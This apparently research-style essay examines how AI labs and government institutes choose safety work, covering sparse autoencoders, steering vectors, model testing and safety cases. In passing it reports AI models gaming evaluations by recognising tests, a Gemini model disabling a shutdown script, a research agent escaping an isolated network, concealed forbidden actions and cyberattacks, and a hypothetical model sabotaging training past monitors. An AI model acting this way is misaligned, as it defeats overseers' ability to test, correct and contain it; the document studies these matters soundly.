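Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It hoped to use them to turn any activation into something people could read, which would have made much other interpretability work easier. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team measured its progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. New designs improved this score, but the team did not know how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful.

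Some invented numbers show why the scores were hard to interpret. Suppose a language model has a prediction error, or loss, of 2.0. The loss rises to 10.0 if researchers delete one layer's activations, and to 2.2 if they replace them with the autoencoder's reconstruction. A common score, "loss recovered", would be

(10.0 − 2.2) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0) = 97.5%.

If it takes ten times as much computing power to lower a model's loss by 0.2, a reconstruction that raises the loss by 0.2 has made the model as poor as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, even though the reconstruction looks nearly perfect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best autoencoders of the time usually did more damage than this. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, agreed in reply that the reconstructions lost a lot, although he thought the conversion to computing power was hard to get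 right. He added that nobody knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality.

The team learned more from testing a prediction that could fail. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict, for example, whether a statement is false. The team expected a probe that used a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than one that used the raw activations, but it generally did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

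Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested such probes when examples were scarce, when one category was much rarer than the other, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. They also tried autoencoders on related tasks, such as spotting poor-quality datasets. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods then achieved similar results.

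Three of the paper's five authors, including Nanda, also co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, so some of the tool's critics had also been developing it. The paper appeared in February 2025, a month before Google DeepMind cut back this work, so in this case the evidence came before the decision.

The team concluded that autoencoders were not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, but still valued them as a way to discover things nobody was looking for. For instance, two researchers who were using autoencoders to study why models invent facts came across features that seemed to track whether a model had any information about a person or thing. By changing these features, they could make the model invent an answer or decline to give one.

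### Reasons to keep the tool, and a reason to doubt it was needed

Other results were less discouraging. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports mixed findings and cites a study in which features learned for recognising text about biological weapons sometimes worked well in other languages. The DeepMind team mentions a study in which autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, except when all the text was in English.

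*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that the fault may lie in how people build and use autoencoders. It studies new combinations of familiar things, such as when a probe trained on French legal documents and English medical ones has to handle French medical documents. Whether separate features help depends on their quality, the procedure for inferring which ones are active, and the task.

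A researcher who is attached to autoencoders can use an explanation like this to continue after any failure. The explanation may also be correct, since early versions of useful tools often perform badly. Google DeepMind could not rule this out, and it judged what to do over the next year without settling what the technique could eventually do.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire raises a more basic doubt. He argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including an example that he and Olah found in 2019. They had seen an image model's representation of a car spread into neurons for dogs and thought the model was storing it there. Cammarata now writes that no later part of the network reads that combination. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in a modern language model have one main job, if their positive and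 negative activations are counted separately. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides supporting measurements. testingthewaters notes that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the study raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, but that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to models with unpublished designs.

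If Cammarata is right, much of the field spent years on a tool for untangling something that was not very tangled. That would be an unusual kind of loose coupling, because the solution fit the problem as researchers understood it. But they had accepted the problem on thin evidence, and with a popular tool for solving it, they had little reason to check. Cammarata has responded by studying neurons directly again, so he too remains an interpretability researcher.

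### A simple tool finds a hidden problem

Interpretability was more successful on the problem of models recognising tests, which hardly existed when the research began. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

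Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness with a steering vector. To make one, researchers record a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one that describes a test and one that describes ordinary use, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. They can then replace the activations *x* with *x* − α*v* as the model runs, where *v* is the difference and α controls the strength of the change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this partly suppressed the awareness, and the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

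The best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, although a year earlier the DeepMind team would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier. Nanda (2025) used the result in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for testing research on concrete tasks.

The tests were contrived and the vector removed only part of the awareness, so the 8% figure doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The vector might also have contained some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case it could have caused the misbehaviour it appeared to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks it is important to check. Even so, the result gave Anthropic a good reason not to believe the 0% figure.

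The same post gives two accounts of how the project began. One is a teaching example about how to plan a project, and isn't presented as history. In it, researchers want to know how well aligned future models are, see that the models' awareness of being tested gets in the way, and look for a way to suppress it. The other describes how Lindsey's team actually started. Someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the steered model blackmailed people more often in the tests. Anyone who had read only the first account would classify the project as risk-led, but curiosity about a familiar tool seems to have started it.

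### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team made a similar change. For years it had mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work by splitting them into readable parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science.

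One reason was that models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what they were doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking without writing it out, people who read only their words will miss more. Britain's AISI shares this concern. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Lindsey's update, repeated a warning from May that some of the most useful ways to monitor AI systems could get worse.

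Another reason was that AI systems had misbehaved outside planned demonstrations. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its activations may contain evidence missing from its own explanations. The team has investigated several such incidents, including one during cyber tests by the British institute.

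There was also a technical reason. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going well. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

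This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them in other ways, including a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents did better with the tool than without it. Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

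Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions indicated such awareness 26% of the time on a popular set of coding problems, but less than 1% of the time in real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. The gap suggests that the tool detects something real, though it could partly be reacting to the kind of task, since coding problems differ from ordinary conversations in many ways.

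Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. With 2027 a few weeks away, they fall well short of reliably detecting most problems.

Anthropic still works on its older tools. In June 2026 its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on sparse autoencoders from its fellowship programme, which called them valuable. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version of another technique for reading out the concepts a model uses midway through its reasoning.

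### Comparing the case with the predictions

| What to observe | Closer to method-led choice | Closer to risk-led choice |
|---|---|---|
| What stayed fixed | Both teams kept their skill in working with activations | Both stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as their main aim, and Google DeepMind cut back sparse autoencoders |
| When the rationale appeared | Olah's research came before Anthropic's 2021 statement of the problem, and curiosity started the Sonnet 4.5 project | Anthropic stated the safety problem before it took up sparse autoencoders |
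| What the agendas shifted with | Results that showed which tools worked | Models that recognised tests, less readable reasoning and real incidents |
| What happened to unsolved problems | Detecting deception is still unreliable after years of work | Both teams keep coming back to it |

Here too, what stayed fixed depends on how broadly the method is defined. Both teams kept their method and moved to new problems if the method is "interpretability", but if it is "sparse autoencoders", Google DeepMind dropped it and kept looking for ways to expose what models conceal.

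The failed tests support the risk-led view less than they seem to. Google DeepMind responded to evidence, but that evidence was about how well a tool worked, not how dangerous anything was. A team that cared only about doing good interpretability research would also have replaced a weak tool with a better one. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring, but probes are still an interpretability tool because they read a model's activations.

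*the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related criticism, that the new approach keeps the same family of tools and changes how researchers measure success. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work this way. It also starts its theory of change with "applying interpretability skills to concrete problems", which fits method-led choice and comparative advantage equally well.

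One of the DeepMind team's investigations is better evidence that the team will put a problem ahead of its tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations. Still, the team chose this example to illustrate its own advice, and outsiders don't know how many of its projects end the same way.

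Anthropic's reasons look more clearly driven by risk, because less readable reasoning and real incidents are new evidence of danger. But the order of events complicates this, since some of the evidence arrived during the past year, the same period over which Lindsey says priorities shifted. The British institute issued its warning in May, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page dates a report on Claude's unintended actions to 9 October 2026, although the actions happened earlier. Evidence that arrived after the shift began may have sped it up but cannot have started it. The Sonnet 4.5 result came earlier and could have started the shift, in which case a success with the method and a new risk would have arrived together.

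Interests could also explain part of the change. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries where customers value explanations, and urged competitors to invest in it if they did not want Anthropic to have that advantage. Lindsey's reasons include the need to communicate clearly with the public about what causes misalignment, which helps a company's reputation as well as its safety. The DeepMind team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google and says it has a lot of autonomy. Neither team has published budgets that would let outsiders check how much these pressures mattered.

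### The records that would decide

The most useful record would be the first message about each investigation at Anthropic. It would show whether the problem usually came first, with the staff responsible for an incident asking the interpretability team for help, or the method did, with the team asking for an incident on which to try a new tool. Drafts of the team's plans from late 2025 onwards would show whether less readable reasoning was already among the reasons for the change or was added later.

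A full list of the Google DeepMind team's projects since March 2025, including those it considered and turned down, would show how often the team solved a problem without looking inside a model, as it did with the shutdown script. If the team rejected ten important problems because simple methods would do, that would be a sensible division of labour as long as other safety teams took them up. If nobody did, the team's skills would have determined which risks Google DeepMind left alone.

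Staff and computing budgets would show whether either company hired fewer interpretability specialists once prompts and simple probes were solving most of its problems, or kept replacing those who left. Individual careers cannot show this. Kantamneni, for example, was first author of the paper that found sparse autoencoders disappointing, and a year later he was at Anthropic helping to build a different kind of autoencoder. He may have gone where he thought he could reduce the most risk, or where he could keep using what he knew. We would learn more about how Anthropic chooses safety work from its reasons for hiring him than from his reasons for joining.

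## Test case: model evaluation at government institutes

Staff at a government institute have to ask a minister before redirecting their work, whereas Google DeepMind and Anthropic could redirect their interpretability teams without doing so. An account of how institute staff choose work therefore has to include politics. John Kingdon included politics in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which adapts the garbage can model to explain why officials take up some subjects and ignore others. He developed this version after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington.

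### Kingdon's three streams

In Kingdon's account, three things develop separately in and around a government.

- **Problems** are conditions that officials come to believe they should do something about, often because of a disaster, a new statistic or complaints about an existing programme.
- **Policies** are proposals. Specialists write, criticise and revise them for years, often before any politician is interested.
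- **Politics** covers elections, changes of minister, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

A policy window is a short period in which someone can join a problem, a proposal and political support. Some windows have known dates, such as an annual budget, while others follow an unexpected event. Kingdon called the people who use these windows policy entrepreneurs. They have put time or money into a proposal, and they wait for a problem to attach it to and a politician who will support it.

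The 1972 model has no stream for politics and leaves much of the matching between problems and proposals to timing, whereas Kingdon's entrepreneurs match them on purpose. In Kingdon's account, specialists have usually dropped the unworkable or unaffordable proposals before a policy window opens, so a solution developed before its problem arose can still suit it. Kingdon mainly explained which subjects and options get serious attention, while Cohen and colleagues modelled how decisions are reached.

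If the window opens because of a problem, officials look for a proposal that addresses it. If it opens because of politics, such as when a new prime minister wants an early achievement, people with proposals look for a problem to justify them.

### How testing became the UK institute's main work

The British institute began as a taskforce whose purpose took some months to settle. The government announced it in April 2023 with £100 million, according to Computer Weekly. In a statement that September, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), ministers still said the money was meant to help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI. They also said they had renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluation.

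In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the safety research and evaluations, while the science department kept the work on public uses of AI and on British capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

This looks like a choice opportunity that opened before anyone had decided which problem it should address. However, Computer Weekly writes that the government created the taskforce to do safety research and to advise on risks and opportunities. Ministers may have had both purposes in mind from the start and separated them later.

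They also had a risk assessment under way. Between April and September 2023, GO-Science, the government's science office, consulted more than 50 experts about the most advanced models. This is good evidence for a risk-led reading, but the dates weaken it because the taskforce had taken up evaluation by 7 September and the GO-Science paper describes the technology as it stood in October. Drafts may have circulated inside the government before then.

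In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) presented risks together with a method for managing them. It wrote that AI might worsen cyberattacks as models improved at writing software, and biological threats as they improved at modelling biology. To manage such risks, it said, "technical evaluations are critical", and a neutral body had to develop them because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". This argument starts from a problem, but it is mostly about who should test models, and the taskforce took for granted that somebody should.

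It also had the means to start quickly:

- **Tools.** ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, looking for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. A cybersecurity firm, Trail of Bits, would help with hacking.
- **Staff.** When the chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the department employed one researcher on frontier AI, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had a team with more than 50 years' experience between them, and it was looking especially for people interested in technical risk assessment.
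- **Access.** Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce deep access to their models.

The international summit at Bletchley Park was eight weeks away. Researchers could adapt existing tests to new models in that time, but they could hardly expect results from a new programme of alignment research. The deadline therefore probably favoured testing, regardless of how valuable testing was.

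Not all of this supports the method-led view. The taskforce wrote that access would let its researchers work on evaluations, so the decision to test may have come before the access. It may also have come before the staff, whom the taskforce recruited partly for this work. Only the tools clearly existed before the taskforce did.

When the UK government founded the institute, it gave reasons for testing that did not depend on a deadline. It said that few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most evaluations took place inside the companies that had built them, where outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge about national security, so only governments could run them. This is an argument from comparative advantage, like the one Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes for its work.

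The institute's legal position also narrowed its options. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It could still warn people about a dangerous product, even though it couldn't stop one. Companies could accept such a body fairly easily, since their own safety frameworks rely on tests similar to the institute's.

Kingdon's model fits these events well. The release of ChatGPT, which the science secretary called a "Sputnik moment", had made the problem prominent. Specialists had already developed tests. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted Britain to lead, and the founding paper promised both a "global hub for safety research" and faster adoption of AI. The summit was a scheduled policy window. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, 11 countries and the leading companies agreed there to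 collaborate on safety evaluations. Hogarth and his recruits acted as policy entrepreneurs, deliberately joining a method to a problem. They could explain why the two belonged together, so the coupling was tighter than in the invented institute whose chemistry team happened to attend the March meeting.

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards. Such an agency would probably have chosen to work on measurement whatever the danger was. Most publications that NIST lists for the institute and its successors are tests, guidance on testing, or ways to interpret the results.

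### New names and what they changed

The UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute's early priorities in 2023 had included biased outputs and discrimination, so its stated problems had changed.

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Staff must also assess rival countries' systems for hidden malicious behaviour and help to ensure American dominance of international standards.

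The centre got its present name in 2026, after President Trump began a campaign to call AI "super intelligence". Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* that in November, during a nationwide halt to flights, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who said "AI".

| Institute and period | Stated problems | Main method | Other work |
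|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023–24 | Weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, bias, weak safeguards, loss of control | Testing | Exploratory safety research |
| UK, 2025–26 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | Testing | Alignment grants, ways to reduce risks, technical standards |
| US, 2023–24 | Safety and security of leading companies' models | Testing | Guidelines for developers |
| US, 2025–26 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, rival countries' systems | Testing | Voluntary standards, opposition to foreign regulation |

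Testing continued while the stated problems changed, as the method-led view predicts. But "testing", like "interpretability", is such a broad label that both institutes would probably have kept it whichever view was right. For example, finding out whether a model can help to make a nerve agent takes different experts from measuring whether it can change people's political opinions. The main problems also lasted. Ministers dropped bias and added rival countries' systems, but cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons were priorities in Britain in 2023 and in America in 2026.

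FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI, developed it with the American centre and tried it on about 30 leading models. The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might have harmful uses, they usually answered it. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

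The partnership grew out of Scale's contact with the original AI Safety Institute. Scale knew how to build tests, and it asked the government which area of national security to start with. The government chose chemistry. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could "build this over and over again across any domains" the government cared about.

That is close to a solution looking for a problem. The partnership began in February 2025 and has lasted through two name changes. But officials who knew about the risks picked the problem, and chemical weapons are in the centre's mandate. The method came first, but the partners may still have chosen how to use it based on risk.

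The two governments can also use similar measurements for different purposes. Since 2025 the American centre has published assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, which fits its instruction to study rivals' systems. The British AI Security Institute tested some of the same models to measure how far freely downloadable AI lags behind the best closed models at hacking. It found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A new minister could give one of these purposes more weight without needing a new test.

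### Staff who left and tests that stayed

If the available people determined the work, the turnover of directors at the American centre, a fairly extreme case of fluid participation, should have disrupted its testing. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's head would run the centre for the time being.

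Testing continued, and by June the centre had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those with OpenAI and Anthropic, which let it evaluate models before and after release. In the autumn it invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. The method therefore seems to depend more on NIST and the mandate than on the director. The specialists who run the tests might matter more, but NIST's list of publications does not show how many of them stayed.

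The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the draft on uplift and with an assessment of a Z.ai model released in August. The centre may have kept publishing methods and findings about Chinese models but stopped publishing its findings about American ones. Congress had begun asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped. If this explanation is right, politics affected which results the centre published more than which tests it ran.

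### Research that testing cannot replace

The strongest evidence against a method-led reading is the British institute's work on alignment. In its founding paper, the institute conceded that evaluations might have fundamental limits, said they were not enough to make AI safe, and committed to supporting promising research that others neglected. It kept that commitment by publishing an alignment agenda three months after ministers renamed it to emphasise security, and then funding outside research through the Alignment Project.

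An institute that only wanted to keep using its tests would have had no reason to do this. Alignment was also not an obvious way to please ministers who had just emphasised crime and national security, though loss of control had been on the institute's list since 2023.

The AI Security Institute has also revised its description of itself. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said that the institute pursued its mission by designing and running evaluations. Its current government page says that it conducts research and develops and tests "mitigations", or ways to reduce risks. So the British institute changed the work itself and did not simply attach new problems to old tests.

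The change in spending was probably modest. The Associated Press reported that the American centre's $10 million a year was about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. Other organisations provided part of the Alignment Project's fund of about £27 million, and if its grants run for several years, the fund is a small part of what the institute spends.

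The choice of method within the alignment programme also partly reflects who worked at the institute. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, had joined more than a year before the alignment team made debate the worked example in its agenda. The institute's leaders may have chosen the problem because of the risk, then settled on debate because Irving already worked there. If the next agenda, written without Irving, gives debate much less space despite no change in the evidence about it, the method-led explanation will look stronger.

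### What ministers decide

The interest-led view explains the names better than its rivals do. The switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" came from the president's preference for the term, not from any new finding about the dangers of AI, and the centre's draft is now about "SI-driven uplift". Because the change was purely political, it helps distinguish between the explanations. So far it appears to have altered the centre's vocabulary far more than its methods.

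The June 2025 change went deeper. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre renegotiated its earlier agreements with companies to match the commerce secretary's directives. The centre's new attention to Chinese models also followed the mandate. But Chinese developers had been closing the gap with American ones, so a centre guided only by risk might have started testing their models too.

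Ministers can also give the work to someone else. In June 2026 a presidential order set up classified tests of AI's hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because it lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The agency's deep knowledge of hacking could explain the choice, but the choice also gave a security agency power over a subject that the civilian centre already covered.

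*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies. The breaches may have sped up the work, but the order in June had already committed officials to testing. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not compare the tests with the danger.

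In Britain, the latest window opened in November 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in September that AI would top the agenda when Britain took over the G20 presidency. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to him that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day.

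The transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* shows all three of Kingdon's streams. The politics came from the G20 presidency. For the problem, Burnham had the letter and organisations' reports of more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. For a policy, he offered four principles, beginning with human control, and Byrne remarked that they echoed a report his own committee had published about two weeks earlier.

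The political decision came first, because Burnham had chosen the subject two months before the letter arrived. That does not mean the danger was a pretext. The institute's staff supplied the evidence and helped to decide which danger he spoke about, so officials and the minister influenced each other. Loss of control had been one of the institute's concerns in 2023, and one would expect a risk-led organisation to return to an unsolved problem in this way.

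The response relied heavily on familiar methods. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and promised new international standards. It also mentioned £500 million from the latest budget for testing advanced AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Yet The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. More tests could show how far current methods fall short, but somebody would still have to develop better ones.

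The institute will have some choice about this, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how the extra £120 million the government promised in October will be divided among testing, research and technical standards. If the directors' warning guides the spending, the share for methods of keeping AI under control should rise. If nearly all the money pays for more evaluations, the institute could still argue that faster-moving models need more testing, but it would have to explain why it did not spend a larger share on the gap its directors described to the prime minister.

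## Which structural changes the evidence supports

The British institute's directors could divide the extra £120 million at an ordinary budget meeting and hope that enough goes to work on the danger they described to the prime minister. They could also change the rules for such meetings to make that danger harder for staff to set aside. Organisations that want risk to guide more of their safety work could make several changes of this kind. All of them have drawbacks, and most of the evidence comes from simulations or from fields such as medicine and energy.

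### Restricting which problems reach a decision

An institute might divide its budget between hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, then hold a separate meeting on each, where staff may discuss only that risk. This is the specialised access of the 1972 model. It almost rules out flight, in which a problem leaves one decision for another.

The evidence comes from simulations, and their results conflict. Specialised access more than doubled the share of choices that resolved a problem in the 1972 runs (0.58, against 0.26 under open access), but in Fioretti and Lomi's rebuilt model it sharply increased the number of unsolved problems. In both, problems waited longer to reach a decision under specialised access. Cohen and colleagues thought a good structure would get problems onto agendas quickly and then solve them quickly, but they never saw one that did both.

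Some problems would also fit the topics of two meetings and could go unfunded as a result. For example, a model that hacks its way out of its developer's control belongs under both hacking and loss of control, and the people in each meeting might assume that the other meeting will fund the work. The institute could keep a small unassigned budget for such cases, but staff could then send any problem they did not want to deal with there.

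### Lowering the load

Staff who work on fewer problems can finish one before they have to move to another decision. In the 1972 simulation, the size of this benefit depended on how overloaded the organisation was at the start.

| Load | Periods choices spent open | Periods problems spent attached to a choice, unsolved | Choices made by flight or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 19.5 | 114.9 | 45% |
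| Moderate | 32.9 | 204.3 | 70% |
| Heavy | 46.1 | 211.1 | 64% |

Reducing the load from moderate to light halves the effort each problem needs. Choices then closed about two-fifths sooner, and far fewer ended in flight or oversight. Reducing the load from heavy to moderate cuts the effort by a third. Choices again closed sooner, but slightly more of them solved nothing. A badly overloaded safety team might therefore shed a third of its work, decide faster, and still leave most of its problems unsolved.

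The queue that Glynn and colleagues describe and the Japanese questionnaires that Takahashi reviewed also suggest that load matters.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research agent reached an outside chatbot from a supposedly isolated network. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the agent exploited a badly configured naming service to send the chatbot questions. OpenAI looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. Because of the pause, staff investigating the leak did not have to keep up with new training runs at the same time, though nobody can say how the investigation would have gone otherwise.

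Few organisations can stop their main work for twelve days. Permanently cutting the number of problems they work on is harder, because someone has to decide which to drop, and a team might drop the ones that don't suit its methods.

### Deadlines

A deadline stops people from carrying an argument from one meeting to the next indefinitely, but it can also force them to leave problems out. For the institute's testing budget, the five researchers needed four periods to supply the 6.6 units of energy that the three problems required. If the director had demanded a decision after three periods, they would have had only 4.95 units. Two problems need 4.4, so they would have had to drop the third. The 1972 simulation had no deadlines, so this is an inference from its arithmetic.

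Deadlines have had mixed results in AI safety. The Bletchley summit gave Britain's taskforce a reason to start quickly, but probably steered it towards tests that already existed. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. But the dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap let outsiders see which goals it postponed.

Setting a date for returning to a problem may be safer than setting a date for choosing a project. If an institute postpones work on loss of control in March because its specialist is busy, it can add the subject to June's agenda before the March meeting ends. This takes a few minutes and doesn't favour any method. It also leaves a record, so someone can later count how often the institute came back to what it postponed.

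### An owner for each risk

At a typical budget meeting, the interpretability team argues for interpretability work and the testing team argues for tests. If no team already has a tool for preventing the theft of models, there may be nobody to argue for that work. An organisation could fix this by giving each major risk its own owner, who is answerable for it. The owner would have money to commission work but no team or method of their own, and so would have less reason to prefer one tool to another.

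The nearest existing arrangement may be OpenAI's advisory group that reviews the risks of new models. Its members are leaders from across the company, and a board committee oversees the decisions based on its advice. But the group considers all the risks in OpenAI's framework together, and its recommendations mainly concern safeguards, whereas an owner would also choose research. Its members may also have their own teams and methods to defend.

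The simulations provide little evidence about owners because no simulated participant is responsible for a problem. The closest comparison is with simulated organisations that restricted who could work on each choice. Cohen and colleagues found that problems in these organisations tended to get onto agendas sooner but stayed unsolved for longer, and that decisions took more time. When each choice had a single participant and any problem could reach it, the organisation solved almost nothing. An owner might do just as badly if colleagues could hand them any number of loosely related problems.

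An owner without a method may also lack the knowledge to judge one, and would then depend on advice from the specialists asking for money. And someone whose budget depends on a risk has a reason to rate it highly. Outside ratings would help with that bias but would add another review.

### Letting a safety case set the next task

Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. Safety cases could also guide research, because once a company has written down every step of its argument, the step with the weakest evidence is an obvious candidate for the next project.

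Nuclear engineering has a numerical version of this. As *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* explains, American regulators expect the designers of a new reactor to show that its core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers map the sequences of failures that could lead to damage and estimate how likely each is.

Suppose an AI company set the same limit, 1 in 10,000 a year, for a model successfully sabotaging its training systems. Sabotage succeeds only if the model attempts it, the monitoring software misses it, and the barriers around the model fail. With invented probabilities, the company's estimate is

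1/10 × 1/50 × 1/40 = 1/20,000,

which is within the limit. But if nobody has tested the barriers, the company has no basis for the 1/40. If it assumes that they always fail, the risk rises to 1 in 500, or 20 times the limit, so testing the barriers becomes the next task. An interpretability team might offer to make attempts rarer instead. To meet the limit that way, it would have to reduce them from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200 and prove that it had.

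The calculation also assumes that the barriers are just as likely to hold when the monitoring has failed. A model clever enough to fool the monitoring software may also be good at getting past barriers. If the barriers failed in half the cases where the monitoring failed, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Finding out whether the two defences fail together would then be a separate research task, and a team that specialised in only one of them might not think of it.

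*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* argues that AI has no science comparable to the nuclear physics on which reactor designers can base their estimates, and that robust safety cases for advanced systems are still "hypothetical objects". The post proposes that basic researchers draw questions from a future safety case, much as practical public health problems helped inspire Pasteur's work on microorganisms.

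OpenAI has begun to move in this direction. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star".

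OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set a firmer requirement. A model goes through three stages: research, use by staff, and release. 日本時事新聞 reported that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move to the next stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

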